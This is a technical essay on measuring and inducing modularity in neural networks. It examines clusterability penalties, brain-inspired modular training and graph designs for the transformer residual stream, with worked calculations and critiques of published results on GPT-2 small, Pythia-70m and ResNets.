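The two runs of k-means number their clusters independently, so the input and output clusters must be paired before computing C. The average of C over all possible pairings is exactly 1/k, because each input cluster is paired with each output cluster in one pairing out of k. The best pairing therefore scores at least 1/k. Golechha and colleagues report a score of 0.2403 with four clusters, which is below 1/4, for Pythia-70m, a small open language model, before they trained it with the penalty. Its scores with six and eight clusters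 were also slightly below 1/k. These scores cannot come from the best pairing, so they understate how clusterable the original model was.

### Training with fixed clusters

An earlier version of the method chose its clusters from the weights. In *Training Neural Networks for Modularity Aids Interpretability*, Golechha, Cope and Schoots (2024) trained image classifiers for one epoch, ran spectral clustering on a layer, and then trained for ten more epochs with a penalty on weights between the clusters. They withdrew the paper in July 2025, saying that some of their interpretations were wrong and that "the techniques did not scale well", and referred readers to the 2025 paper for corrected results.

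The 2025 method squares the weights, so positive and negative ones cannot cancel. It also drops the search for clusters. Golechha and colleagues found that gradient-based clusters gave training a slightly better start, but that the advantage later disappeared. They therefore use fixed contiguous blocks and pair them in order: the first quarter of the inputs with the first quarter of the outputs, and so on. The loss is

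L = L_CE − λ Σᵤ Cᵤ

where L_CE is the ordinary prediction loss and the sum runs over the penalized matrices. (The paper gives the second term a plus sign in one place, which works only if the term falls as C rises, as 1 − C does.) The main setting is λ = 40, and other values gave similar results.

The derivative of C shows what the penalty does to individual weights. If S is the sum of the squared weights in the matrix, then

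∂C/∂Wᵢⱼ = 2Wᵢⱼ(1 − C)/S for a weight inside a cluster

∂C/∂Wᵢⱼ = −2Wᵢⱼ C/S for a weight between clusters

Under plain gradient descent, all weights between clusters shrink at the same percentage rate, while weights inside clusters grow just enough to keep S nearly constant. With four clusters, the penalty acts as weight decay on three quarters of the matrix, and this decay becomes stronger as C approaches 1. Because S is large in a matrix with 2.4 million weights, λ has to be large too. Computing C takes a single pass over the matrix, which adds little computation to training because a batch of several thousand tokens already uses every weight several thousand times.

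A complete split also reduces what a layer can represent. Golechha and colleagues use the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, which implies that n dimensions can hold about e^(ε²n/8) directions that are perpendicular to within a tolerance ε. For ε = 0.5, the 768 coordinates of GPT-2 small can hold about 26 billion such directions, while four separate blocks of 192 can hold about 400 each, or 1,600 in total. Golechha and colleagues count this as a benefit because interpretability researchers have fewer directions to search. However, because the split reduces capacity, training may favor weights that work around it.

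### Which matrices the penalty covered

The most complete result is for a one-layer transformer that adds numbers modulo 113. It has a width of 128, four attention heads and no LayerNorm. Golechha and colleagues report that it solved the task with every component completely clusterable.

That cannot include both the embedding and the unembedding, at least if the clusters match throughout the model. Suppose it did, with four clusters. The tokens for the lowest quarter of the numbers would write only to the first block of coordinates, and that block would affect only the scores of the lowest quarter of the answers. To compute 3 + 50, the model has to raise the score of 53. But the cluster that sets this score would receive the 50 and not the 3, so some matrix has to combine the two numbers.

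The model also uses ReLU, so rescaling neurons could have inflated its scores, although strong weight decay worked against this. A frequency analysis of its embeddings suggested it had learned the same algorithm as earlier models trained without the penalty. The model has only one task, so there were no separate capabilities to find.

Golechha and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 small and Pythia-70m on Wikipedia text, applying the penalty only to MLP matrices. In GPT-2 small, they first raised C for each matrix separately until it stopped improving or the model's predictions got worse. The input matrices reached higher scores than the output matrices in every layer except the first. They then trained all 12 input matrices together and kept the model from the end of the first epoch to avoid overfitting. They appear to have used this model for their specialization tests. If so, the penalty covered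 a third of the weights in the model's layers and did not restrict connections in the MLP output matrices or the attention layers, which total 28,311,552 weights each.

On Pythia-70m, two epochs of fine-tuning were enough to raise C from about chance to above 0.94:

| Clusters | Chance | C before | C after | Signal from other clusters, relative to own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.601 | 0.983 | 13% |
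| 4 | 0.250 | 0.240 | 0.966 | 19% |
| 5 | 0.200 | 0.211 | 0.963 | 20% |
| 6 | 0.167 | 0.161 | 0.955 | 22% |
| 8 | 0.125 | 0.120 | 0.946 | 24% |

The last column gives the size of the signal a typical unit receives from other clusters, relative to the signal from its own. This ratio of standard deviations is √((1 − C)/C) if all inputs are equally variable and uncorrelated. With four clusters, the signal from the other three is still about a fifth as large as the signal from the unit's own cluster.

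Squaring also makes the split look cleaner than it would in Filan's graph. At a C of 0.966, a typical weight between clusters is a ninth the size of a typical weight inside one, but there are three times as many weights between clusters as inside them. The weights between clusters would therefore still make up roughly a quarter of the total in absolute values.

Rescaling alone does not explain the improvement, however. LayerNorm lets the model increase one coordinate's gain and shrink the weights that read it, but this shrinks the weights within and between clusters alike. Rescaling could therefore raise C only as far as the score of the single cleanest coordinate. Unless some coordinate was almost perfectly clean beforehand, fine-tuning must have removed real connections. Golechha and colleagues report no prediction losses alongside these scores, so it is unclear how much the removal worsened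 Pythia's predictions.

### Switching clusters on and off

Golechha and colleagues use two tests to check whether the clusters have separate functions. In an ON test, they set the activations of all clusters but one to zero and check whether that cluster is sufficient for a prediction. In an OFF test, they zero a single cluster and check whether it is necessary.

On CIFAR-10 the clusters did specialize. One of the four was necessary and sufficient for recognizing trucks, and another for deer. Golechha and colleagues also pruned the network separately for each label, keeping only the connections that mattered for that label. In a network trained without the penalty, these label-specific circuits had 61% more parameters on average.

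The GPT-2 small result is harder to interpret, because the paper explains the same chart in two incompatible ways. The chart sorts test samples by a number from 1 to 4, and the penalized model has many more samples at the low end than a model fine-tuned without the penalty. The main text defines this number as how many clusters a sample needs. By that definition, most samples in the penalized model need only one or two clusters, which would suggest specialization.

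In an appendix, Golechha and colleagues say they computed the number by taking samples that the full model predicted correctly and running each one four times, with only one cluster left on, a different one each time. The number is how many of the four clusters failed on their own. It is 1 if three of the clusters could each handle the sample alone, and 4 if none could. About 30% of samples were at 4 in the model without the penalty, compared with about 1% in the penalized model.

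The appendix is more reliable because it gives the procedure, and under its definition the chart shows redundancy. If each sample belonged to one specialized cluster, the other three would fail and the sample would be at 3. Instead, most clusters could replace each other. Many of these predictions may also hardly depend on the MLP neurons, because the attention layers and the residual stream keep working when the clusters are off. Running the model with all four clusters off would show whether this is true.

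Golechha and colleagues conclude that a model's modules specialize when it is trained to be modular. The CIFAR-10 results support this, but the GPT-2 chart does not when read using the appendix's definition. A high C therefore doesn't guarantee that a language model's abilities have moved into different clusters.

C leaves no place for computation that every ability needs, which may be an obstacle. Each unit must belong to exactly one cluster, so four clusters that all need basic grammar must each learn it or get it from somewhere outside the penalized matrices. *CORTEX* (Meng, Tang and Wong, 2026) avoids this with a shared module and a specialized module for each domain, such as legal text or arithmetic. It divides the MLP neurons into blocks, treats each attention head as a group, and gives every group adjustable shares in the modules. A group moves towards the shared module if different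 domains push its weights in similar directions, and towards a specialized one if a single domain dominates its gradient. The method works on models as large as Qwen3-32B and needs no weight graph, but it requires labelled domains during training and does not prevent the modules from exchanging information through the residual stream.

### Penalizing the length of connections

Brain-Inspired Modular Training, or BIMT, applies a penalty to separate matrices without choosing any clusters in advance. Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, give every neuron a position in space, with each layer on its own line, and add this cost to the training loss:

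λ Σ (length of the connection) × |weight|

The method penalizes longer connections more, so neurons that work together tend to end up near each other. Gradient descent alone often leaves some long connections in place, so about every 200 steps the method swaps each of the most important neurons with whichever neuron in the same layer gives the largest reduction in the penalty. The swap exchanges the neurons' weights too, so it doesn't change the network's function.

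To adapt this to a transformer, Liu and colleagues penalize every trained matrix that multiplies a vector, including the embedding, the unembedding and all the attention matrices. They can swap a dimension inside a head only with another dimension of the same head, although they can also swap whole heads within a layer. They can swap residual coordinates only if every layer that uses the stream makes the same swap. They remove LayerNorm because it conflicts with the aim of making activations sparse.

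The method was tested on a two-layer transformer with a width of 32 and one head. The model is given a number x₁, the product wx₁, and a new number x, and has to predict wx. The trained network was extremely sparse, and its loss rose from 0.000072 to 0.00018. Its graph shows at a glance which neurons are active, but the value of w is encoded nonlinearly in pairs of neurons rather than in any single one.

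A clean graph can mislead. Liu and colleagues trained an MLP to add numbers modulo 59, and BIMT divided it into three parallel modules. Although the weights separated cleanly, the modules were not separate abilities. All three worked on the same sums and combined their results, much like a vote. Removing one cut accuracy from 100% to between 15% and 34%, depending on the module.

Nainani (2024), in *Evaluating Brain-Inspired Modular Training in Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested whether BIMT helps software find the circuit behind a particular behaviour. Circuits for detecting circles in handwritten digits reproduced the full network's outputs more closely when they came from the BIMT network (average error 1.27) than when they came from a network with ordinary L1 regularization (2.34). For straight lines, the errors were 1.33 and 1.38, a difference well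 within the margin of uncertainty. The search took 93.8 seconds on the BIMT network and 95.4 seconds on a dense one. Training with swaps needed almost 1.5 times as much memory. Nainani used only an MLP trained on MNIST and left transformers to future work.

### Clean matrices that mix when combined

Even if every matrix has a perfect score, the model as a whole may not be separable. For example, a network could have inputs x and y, hidden neurons a, b, c and d, and outputs p and q. The first matrix sends x to a and b, and y to c and d. The second adds a and c to get p, and b and d to get q. Every connection has weight 1.

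In the first matrix, one cluster contains x, a and b and the other contains y, c and d. In the second, one cluster contains a, c and p and the other contains b, d and q. C is 1 for both matrices. But if we leave out the nonlinear function, p and q both equal x + y, so the product of the two matrices has four equal entries and a C of 0.5, the level expected by chance.

The two matrices group the hidden neurons differently. If each matrix independently divides the same neurons into k equal clusters, only 1/k of the neurons are in matching clusters. With four clusters, three quarters of the signal crosses from one cluster to another within the layer. Renumbering the clusters hardly helps. For the 3,072 neurons in a GPT-2 small layer, the best of the 24 possible pairings would typically match about 27% instead of 25%.

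The contiguous blocks of Golechha and colleagues solve this problem. Neuron 100 is in the first quarter of both the MLP input matrix's outputs and the output matrix's inputs, so it belongs to the first cluster in both graphs. Likewise, residual coordinate 100 belongs to the first cluster in every layer. The separate graphs therefore share one set of clusters across the whole model, even though no edges connect them. If both MLP matrices follow the blocks, each cluster of neurons reads from and writes to the same residual coordinates.

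Golechha and colleagues say they choose contiguous blocks "without loss of generality". This is true of a model that starts from random weights, because before training any block of units is as good as any other of the same size.

A pretrained model is different, but its MLP neurons still aren't a problem, because we can reorder each layer's neurons separately without changing what the model computes. Before fine-tuning, we could move each neuron to the block whose coordinates it reads most strongly. As a baseline, this reordering raises C only from 0.25 to about 0.28 for random Gaussian weights in a matrix of GPT-2 small's size, so a larger increase would be evidence of existing structure.

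All the layers share one order of the residual coordinates, so the same division into groups applies to every matrix. There are more than 10⁴⁵⁶ ways to divide 768 coordinates into four equal groups, and using the stored order picks one arbitrarily. If another division fits the trained weights better, the penalty will destroy useful connections that the better division would have kept. It is somewhat reassuring that good initial clusters lose their advantage during training, but Golechha and colleagues illustrate the benefit of such clusters on a small CIFAR-10 network, not a pretrained language model. Fine-tuning the same model with several random divisions and comparing the losses at equal C would show how much the choice matters. BIMT's swaps are one way to search for a better division, although in GPT-2 small each swap of two coordinates would have to change every matrix connected to the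 stream.

### Unpenalized attention can reconnect the clusters

Even when the blocks are aligned, attention heads can move information between clusters if the penalty covers only the MLPs, because a head can read from any residual coordinate and write to any other. Without a penalty, we would expect a head's output-value matrix to have a C of about 1/4 for four blocks, with the other three quarters of its squared weight connecting different clusters' coordinates.

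The mixing builds up over the layers. Suppose the stream has two blocks of one coordinate each, and the MLPs keep them perfectly separate. Each attention layer has one head that attends to the current position and adds half the sum of the two coordinates to each of them. A signal that begins as (1, 0) becomes (1.5, 0.5) after one attention layer, (2.5, 1.5) after two and (4.5, 3.5) after three. The second block's share of the signal rises from 0 to 25%, then 37.5%, then almost 44%, even though every MLP matrix has a C of 1.

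Fine-tuning can favor this route. If a prediction needs information from two clusters, the penalty discourages the MLPs from combining it, but the heads can combine it without penalty. The model could therefore be as entangled as before, even if C is high in the MLP matrices and the prediction loss has barely changed. Measuring C for the output-value matrices before and after fine-tuning, with the same blocks of coordinates, would show whether the heads had taken over some of the mixing.

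The obvious remedy is to penalize the attention matrices too and assign each head to one cluster. GPT-2 small has 12 heads per layer, which divide evenly among four clusters but not among five or eight. Restricting the heads this way would probably make the model somewhat less accurate. In *The Dual-Stream Transformer*, Kerce and Fox (2026) built language models with 29 million parameters in which they could control how much the heads exchange information. Keeping the heads fully independent raised the validation loss by 8% compared with ordinary dense mixing. Letting heads exchange signals only through a single number for each pair of heads raised it by 2.5%. Their design differs from a transformer with a clusterability penalty, but the results suggest that separate clusters need some communication. A graph of isolated matrices cannot represent how much communication remains.

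## Linking the layers through the residual stream

Layers pass information to each other through the residual stream, so a graph of the whole model has to account for it. The copied-stream graph adds a new set of 768 nodes for the stream after every attention and MLP layer, and joins each coordinate to its next copy with an identity edge that represents the skip connection. The shared-stream graph uses a single set of 768 nodes for the whole model, and every read and write matrix attaches to it. The virtual-weight graph leaves the stream out and joins each neuron directly to the neurons in later layers that read what it writes.

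The table gives the sizes for GPT-2 small when the only other nodes are MLP neurons. Attention and the embeddings would add more.

| Design | Residual nodes | All nodes | Edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied stream | 19,200 | 56,064 | 56,623,104 weights and 18,432 identity edges |
| Shared stream | 768 | 37,632 | 28,311,552 |
| Virtual weights | 0 | 36,864 | 622,854,144 |

The copied stream needs 25 sets of nodes, one for the embeddings' output and one for each of the 24 attention and MLP layers. If the graph is undirected, the shared stream has half as many weight edges, because each neuron's read weight and write weight for a coordinate merge into one edge.

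### Identity edges in metanetworks

The copied-stream design comes from research on metanetworks, which are neural networks that take another network's weights as input and predict something about it, such as its accuracy. Reordering the input network's neurons should not change the metanetwork's answer. In *Graph Metanetworks for Processing Diverse Neural Architectures*, Lim, Maron and colleagues (2023) achieve this by turning the weights into a graph and processing it with a graph neural network, whose predictions don't depend on the order of the nodes.

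A residual connection has no parameters, but it limits how coordinates can be reordered. Coordinate 5 of a layer's input is added to coordinate 5 of its output, so the same reordering must apply to both. Lim and colleagues therefore represent the connection as a parameter-free edge with its weight fixed at 1, since the input passes through unchanged.

Wolanowsky, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026), in *Graph Metanetworks for Transformer Based Language Models*, extend the method to complete language models. They use the same chain of copies and add another copy of the coordinates for every attention head, which would give GPT-2 small 129,792 residual nodes. They prove that two models have the same graph, up to renaming nodes, exactly when certain kinds of function-preserving changes turn one model into the other. These include reorderings and, in one version of the graph, changes of basis inside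 the heads, but not rotations of the stream.

The graphs preserve useful information. In one experiment, the metanetwork had to find which weights of a small language model had changed during fine-tuning. It was right for 95.2% of the weights, compared with 90.4% with the older graph design.

These results don't establish whether the graph is suitable for clustering. The proof needs the identity edges to have a label that distinguishes them from ordinary weights, but it works for any fixed number on those edges. *CrossGMN* (Dayan, Eitan and Maron, 2026) allows even more freedom. Its metanetwork predicts the weights of a small network from those of a large one, using added edges to pass information between the two networks' graphs. Any choice of which hidden layers to join respects the symmetries, and a sparse choice worked about as well as joining every pair. In a graph built for clustering,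 each of those edges would change the n-cut.

### How much should an identity edge weigh?

Suppose the graph includes only the MLP matrices, which are the ones Golechha and colleagues penalized in GPT-2 small. If the identity edges have weight 0, the graph splits into 12 disconnected pieces, one for each MLP. Making each piece a cluster gives a perfect n-cut of 0, whatever the MLP weights are. Adding the attention layers reconnects the pieces, because each attention layer writes to the copy of the residual stream that the next MLP reads. But this is the graph of a transformer without skip connections, in which a layer's output reaches only the next layer directly.

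A large identity weight makes it expensive to separate two copies of the same coordinate, so all 25 copies end up in one cluster. This is what we want if a cluster is to own the same coordinates at every depth. Unfortunately, the identity edges also add to the volume of each cluster. If the clusters keep all copies together, then

n-cut = Σᵢ (weight leaving cluster i) / (volᵢ + 48wnᵢ)

where w is the identity weight, nᵢ is the number of coordinates in cluster i, and volᵢ is the cluster's volume without identity edges. The factor is 48 because each coordinate has 24 identity edges with two ends each. As w grows, every term shrinks towards zero, however entangled the model is.

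The next table shows the size of the effect for a model whose weights have no structure and an average absolute value of 0.05. The middle column gives the result of dividing the coordinates and neurons into four equal clusters that run through the whole model. The last column gives the result of cutting the model into four slices by depth, with three MLPs in each.

| Identity weight | n-cut, clusters of coordinates | n-cut, slices by depth |
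|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 0 |
| 1 | 2.98 | 0.003 |
| 154 | 1.50 | 0.25 |
| 1,536 | 0.27 | 0.46 |
| 15,360 | 0.03 | 0.50 |

At an identity weight of 1, which Lim and colleagues use, slicing by depth gives an almost perfect, near-zero n-cut, so a clustering algorithm would find only the order of the layers. Including the attention matrices would raise the slices' n-cut only to about 0.08 if their weights were of similar size. Above an identity weight of about 920, the clusters of coordinates have a better n-cut than the slices, but at those weights even a random model has an n-cut that looks excellent.

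Comparing the model with its shuffles partly corrects for the effect of the identity edges. Shuffling keeps the total weight of each matrix, so the identity edges shrink the model's score and the shuffled scores by about the same factor, and their ratio stays roughly the same. An n-cut from a copied-stream graph means little without that comparison and the value of w.

Activations could suggest a less arbitrary weight. *The hidden graphs behind residual connections* (2026), a blog post, treats the states of the stream at different depths as nodes and measures how similar they are. If the layers between two states add an update whose length is ρ times that of the earlier state, at an angle φ to it, the cosine similarity of the states is

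(1 + ρ cos φ) / √(1 + ρ² + 2ρ cos φ)

An update perpendicular to the residual stream and half as long leaves a cosine similarity of 0.89 between the stream before and after the update. We could give identity edges more weight where the stream changes little, but the graph would then depend on a sample of text as well as on the parameters.

A simpler solution is to set the identity weight to 0 and require all copies of a coordinate to share a cluster. Merging nodes in the same cluster changes neither the cut nor the volumes, so this gives exactly the n-cut of the shared-stream graph.

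### The ResNet scores

The same question applies to the ResNets that Filan and colleagues scored, because their graph definition does not mention skip connections. If they split units that feed several layers into separate neurons, as Hod and colleagues later did, the graphs had no identity edges, and the n-cuts describe the ResNets without their skip connections.

| Network | n-cut | Mean of shuffles | Difference |
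|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 7.90 | 8.51 | 7.2% |
| ResNet-34 | 6.318 | 6.375 | 0.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 4.125 | 4.185 | 1.4% |

The deeper networks have much lower n-cuts, but so do their shuffles, probably because of slicing by depth. Dividing a chain of equal layers into 12 slices of m layers each gives a total n-cut of about 12/m, so a 48-layer chain would have an n-cut of about 3 with any weights.

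ResNet-50's n-cut is about 60 standard deviations below the mean for shuffled versions of its weights, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. But the gap is only 0.06, so the low score comes almost entirely from the architecture rather than from how training arranged the weights. These numbers are therefore weak evidence that networks with skip connections learn separate modules, and they don't show how a ResNet would score if the graph included those connections.

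### One set of nodes for the whole stream

The shared-stream graph suits a clusterability penalty with fixed clusters, because each coordinate belongs to one cluster throughout the model and there is no identity weight to choose. It is also the smallest of the designs that keep the neurons' individual read and write weights.

Its main weakness is that the coordinates become hubs. In the MLP-only graph of GPT-2 small, each coordinate has 73,728 weights attached, while each neuron has 1,536. Every edge joins a coordinate to a neuron, so the coordinates hold exactly half of the total volume despite being 2% of the nodes. A single coordinate with a large share of the weight can substantially raise the n-cut of otherwise separate clusters. Suppose four equal clusters are separate except for one coordinate, which has 10% of the total edge weight and connects equally to all four. Whichever cluster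 it joins, three quarters of its weight crosses a boundary, and the n-cut rises from 0 to 0.29.

Merging the copies also discards the order of the layers. There are 144 ways to pick one MLP that writes to a coordinate and one that reads from it. The writer comes before the reader in only 66 of them. In the other 78, the writer cannot affect the reader while the model processes a token, but the graph connects them just as strongly.

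This may matter less in deep models. *Branch Specialization*, an article in the journal Distill, describes residual blocks as, to some extent, parallel branches. It offers the hypothesis that a layer's exact depth doesn't matter in very deep networks such as ResNet-152.

Experiments on language models provide some evidence too. *The hidden graphs behind residual connections* discusses experiments in which David Ng made a model run a block of its middle layers twice. On the second pass, the earlier layers in the block read a stream that the later ones had already changed. The model still improved, by about 8% on a mathematics benchmark and 18% on one for multi-step reasoning. Repeating a single middle layer almost always made the model worse.

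The improvement suggests that the middle layers use the stream in compatible ways, which is the assumption behind the shared nodes. But according to the post, the match is likely to be poorer if the repeated block extends into the early or late layers, where a coordinate may have a different role. Clustering the early, middle and late layers separately would show whether the same groups of coordinates appear in each.

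### Virtual weights

The residual stream is a sum, so we can trace each contribution to a neuron's input back to the component that wrote it. If we ignore normalization, an earlier MLP neuron in GPT-2 small contributes its activation times the dot product of its 768 write weights with the later neuron's 768 read weights. Elhage and colleagues call these dot products virtual weights. The virtual weights between two MLP layers form the 3,072 by 3,072 matrix W_in W_out.

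Virtual weights avoid several problems. They keep the order of the layers, since each edge runs from a writer to a later reader. Rotating the stream leaves them unchanged, because both vectors in the dot product rotate together. They also account for cancellation between coordinates. If one neuron writes (1, 1) and a later one reads (1, −1), the virtual weight is 1 − 1 = 0, and no signal passes directly between them. The other two designs still link these neurons through two strong paths.

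Linking every pair of MLP layers makes the graph dense. GPT-2 small has 66 such pairs, which give 11 times as many edges as there are MLP weights. A model of the same width with 24 layers would have 276 pairs, so doubling the depth roughly quadruples the number of edges.

Most of these edges are weak, but together they can hide the strong ones. Two random directions in 768 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.036 in absolute value, so even unrelated neurons are weakly connected. Suppose all read and write vectors have length 1, and a neuron has one strong connection to a later layer, with a cosine of 0.5. The absolute values of its accidental connections to that layer's other neurons add up to about 88. If we square the cosines instead, the accidental connections add up to 4 and the strong connection contributes 0.25. Squaring reduces the problem considerably, but a threshold or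 a random baseline is still necessary.

Squares also make training with a penalty cheaper. If the clusters are fixed, we never have to list the edges. Let R contain the read weights of one cluster's neurons in a layer, and let W contain the write weights of another cluster's neurons in an earlier layer. The sum of the squared virtual weights between them is

‖RW‖² = tr(RᵀR · WWᵀ)

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Both RᵀR and WWᵀ are 768 × 768, and we can add up WWᵀ over all the earlier layers before multiplying. The work then grows in proportion to the depth instead of its square. For GPT-2 small, it takes about an eleventh of the arithmetic needed to compute every edge, which is comparable to training on a few hundred extra tokens per step.

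Each virtual weight describes only a direct connection. A signal can also pass through the layers in between. Since it can go through or skip each of the 24 attention and MLP layers, there are 2²⁴, or about 17 million, routes from the embeddings to the output. The graph represents the longer routes as chains of edges, as an ordinary feed-forward graph does. Attention layers need their own virtual weights, and leaving these layers out would hide the mixing they can do between clusters.

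### Directed and undirected cuts

Filan's n-cut ignores the direction of each edge. In a shared-stream graph, it therefore treats two neurons that read the same coordinate as being as closely connected as a neuron that writes to the coordinate and a later one that reads it. One neuron affects the other only in the second case. Two otherwise unrelated capabilities could both read the same information about the current word, and this shared reading would increase the n-cut of a partition that separates them.

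The metanetwork graphs have directed edges, but Lim and colleagues often let their metanetwork pass messages both ways along an edge, and Wolanowsky and colleagues do so in every layer of theirs. Passing messages both ways helps a metanetwork gather information, but scoring separability requires knowing which cluster depends on which.

Suppose a grammar cluster feeds a law cluster and an arithmetic cluster, which are not connected to each other. The connections within each cluster have a total weight of 10, as do the connections from grammar to each of the other two. The undirected n-cut is 20/40 + 10/30 + 10/30, or about 1.17. It stays the same if we reverse the connections between clusters, so that law and arithmetic both feed grammar.

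A directed score can use two fractions for each cluster: the share of its outgoing weight that goes to other clusters, and the share of its incoming weight that comes from them. With the original arrows, the values are:

| Cluster | Outgoing share | Incoming share |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar | 0.67 | 0 |
| Law | 0 | 0.5 |
| Arithmetic | 0 | 0.5 |

We could remove the law cluster without affecting the other two, because it sends them nothing, but we could not run it alone, because half of its input comes from grammar. The grammar cluster could run alone, but removing it would damage the other two. If the aim is to delete one capability and keep the rest, a penalty should therefore target the outgoing share of that capability's cluster. Penalizing the undirected n-cut would also push the model to cut the law cluster off from grammar, which would make the model worse at law without making the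 cluster easier to remove.

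## Choosing the basis of the residual stream

If a graph's nodes are residual coordinates, its score depends on the basis, whether its edges are directed or undirected. Building such a graph for GPT-2 small therefore requires choosing 768 perpendicular directions as its nodes. A graph of virtual weights avoids this choice, but it has no nodes for the stream, so it can't show which part of the stream a cluster uses.

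### The stored coordinates

The easiest option is to keep the coordinates of the stored weights, but this makes sense only if something distinguishes them from other directions. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, looked for evidence of such a distinction in a model with 200 million parameters and 1,280 residual coordinates. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 of the coordinates reached values above 6, far outside the normal range.

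Kurtosis measurements also show that the residual stream's large values line up with the stored axes. Kurtosis is the average fourth power of a vector's coordinates divided by the square of their variance. If the model used random directions for its features, the coordinates would look like draws from a Gaussian distribution, which has a kurtosis of 3. The measured kurtosis was far higher, but it fell to almost exactly 3 after a random rotation of the stream.

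The outliers remained when Elhage and colleagues removed LayerNorm's mean subtraction and used one gain for all coordinates, so outliers can arise without LayerNorm's separate treatment of each coordinate, which had seemed a likely cause. *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Neural Network Training* (2024) reports outliers with every kind of normalization it compared, including one with no trained gains.

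Another experiment placed a fixed random rotation between the stream and the layers during training. The large values then appeared in the coordinates in which the layers computed, while the stream had a kurtosis of about 3. When every read and write had a different rotation, the outliers nearly vanished from the layers too. These models predicted text as well as the original, so a transformer doesn't need special axes to work well.

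The remaining possible explanation was the optimizer. Adam, the usual choice for language models, divides each weight's step by the recent size of that weight's gradient. In *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, Caples and Neuhaus trained the same 12-million-parameter model with Adam and with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which doesn't do this. Kurtosis rose to more than 100 above the Gaussian value with Adam and stayed near it with SGD, although SGD needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss.

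Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, gives the mathematical reason. Adam squares each entry of the gradient, and squaring the entries of a rotated vector gives a different result from rotating the squared entries. Only reorderings and sign flips of the coordinates leave Adam's training path unchanged, the same changes that Sweeney found explicit RMSNorm gains allow. Singh's transformer experiment trained two copies of a model that differed only by a rotation of the query-key basis inside heads. The copies diverged at the first Adam step, and by the end of training their query-key matrices were 56% apart.

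The axes also seem to help Adam. In *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (2024), a model the size of GPT-2 small trained worse after a random rotation of its parameters, and worst when the rotation mixed parameters from different layers. These rotations mix far more than the residual coordinates, which may be why rotating only the stream did no harm.

The case for the stored basis is therefore weaker for models trained with other optimizers. Muon sets all the singular values of each update matrix to 1, so it doesn't favor any particular basis. *MUON+* (2026) describes Adam and its variant AdamW as still dominant, but lists Kimi and GLM among the production systems that use Muon. *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2025) combined Muon with a single normalization gain and a learned projection of the embeddings.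 The resulting 1.4-billion-parameter model had a kurtosis only 0.04 above the Gaussian value. In such a model, the stored axes may be no better than random ones.

Even in models trained with Adam, the evidence covers only a few coordinates. If 767 of GPT-2 small's 768 coordinates had a Gaussian distribution and the other was 21 times their typical size, the kurtosis would be about 104. So kurtosis can be very high even if 767 of the coordinates mean nothing individually.

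Outlier coordinates make poor nodes. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) reports that the largest weights in its models act on these coordinates, which would make them hubs in a weight graph. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports persistent outliers in Qwen3, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-OSS. In Qwen3-235B, coordinate 1423 is large for most tokens, whatever the text. The paper argues that the model uses the outliers to adjust the scale of all the other coordinates through RMSNorm, and carries little content in them. The RMSNorm gains support this, since an outlier's gain can be as low as 0.006 when the average is around 1. Folding the gains into the read matrices therefore shrinks the outlier's read edges, but its write edges stay large. A coordinate that rescales all the others belongs to no single cluster, so it should probably be left out of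 the clustering and reported separately.

One could test the stored basis directly by comparing its score with the scores of many random rotations of the same model, searching for the best clusters each time. This test requires only the weights. If the stored basis scores no better than the rotations, there is no reason to use it for clustering.

### Principal components

Principal component analysis (PCA) chooses axes from the model's activations. SliceGPT, an earlier method by Ashkboos and other researchers, uses it to make the residual stream narrower. Thrash, Chen and Kolouri (2026), in *Output-Aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models*, state its objective. Let Σ be the average of xxᵀ over the stream vectors x in a sample of text, and let the columns of U be the directions to delete. SliceGPT minimizes

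tr(UᵀΣU)

which is the average squared length that the deletion removes. The solution is to delete the eigenvectors of Σ with the smallest eigenvalues. This takes some forward passes and one eigendecomposition for each layer, so it is cheap.

PCA ranks directions by how much the activations vary along them, regardless of which components use them. Suppose one module writes and reads a signal s on the first axis, and another writes and reads a signal t on the second. The modules are completely separate, and C is 1. If s and t vary equally and have any positive correlation, the principal components are s + t and s − t, a 45-degree rotation that lowers C to 0.5. If s has four times the variance of t and their correlation is 0.3, the axes turn by only 11 degrees and C is 0.96. C therefore depends on the statistics of the text as well as on how the model is wired.

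A separate PCA for each layer also complicates the skip connections, because a transition matrix has to convert the stream from one layer's basis to the next. In GPT-2 small's copied-stream graph, the 24 transitions would contain up to 14,155,776 weights instead of 18,432 identity edges. A single PCA for the whole model avoids the transition matrices but fits each layer less well.

Thrash and colleagues improve the pruning by considering the effect of each direction on the model's output. They estimate a matrix H that measures how much the predicted probabilities change when the stream moves slightly in a given direction. Their objective is

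tr(UᵀΣU UᵀHU)

so a direction is safe to delete if it varies little or if the output hardly responds to it. As this is hard to minimize directly, they take the smallest eigenvectors of τΣ + H/τ, where τ sets the balance between the two matrices. After deleting 30% of the stream of Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, they got a perplexity of 30.14, compared with 57.17 for SliceGPT and 11.76 for the full model.

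This is a better measure of importance, but two directions can be equally important and still belong to different modules. If the output is equally sensitive to s and t, H is a multiple of the identity. Adding H to Σ doesn't change the eigenvectors, so C is still 0.5.

### A basis built from gradients

The Local Interaction Basis was an attempt to find directions that interact with as few others as possible. Lucius Bushnaq, who had proposed in 2022 to change the basis before measuring modularity, developed it with colleagues at Apollo Research. Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024), in *The Local Interaction Basis*, describe two steps for each layer:

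1. Find the principal components of the activations, drop those with almost no variance, and rescale the rest to have equal variance.
2. Calculate the gradient of every feature in the next layer with respect to every remaining direction, over a sample of text. Stack these gradients into one matrix, use its right singular vectors as the new axes, and drop the directions that hardly affect the next layer.

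The second step needs the next layer's features, so the procedure starts at the output and works backwards. The edges of the graph come from integrated gradients, which estimate how much of a feature's value is due to each feature in the previous layer. A clustering algorithm then looks for modules. Rescaling the axes doesn't inflate the result, because integrated gradients account for changes of scale.

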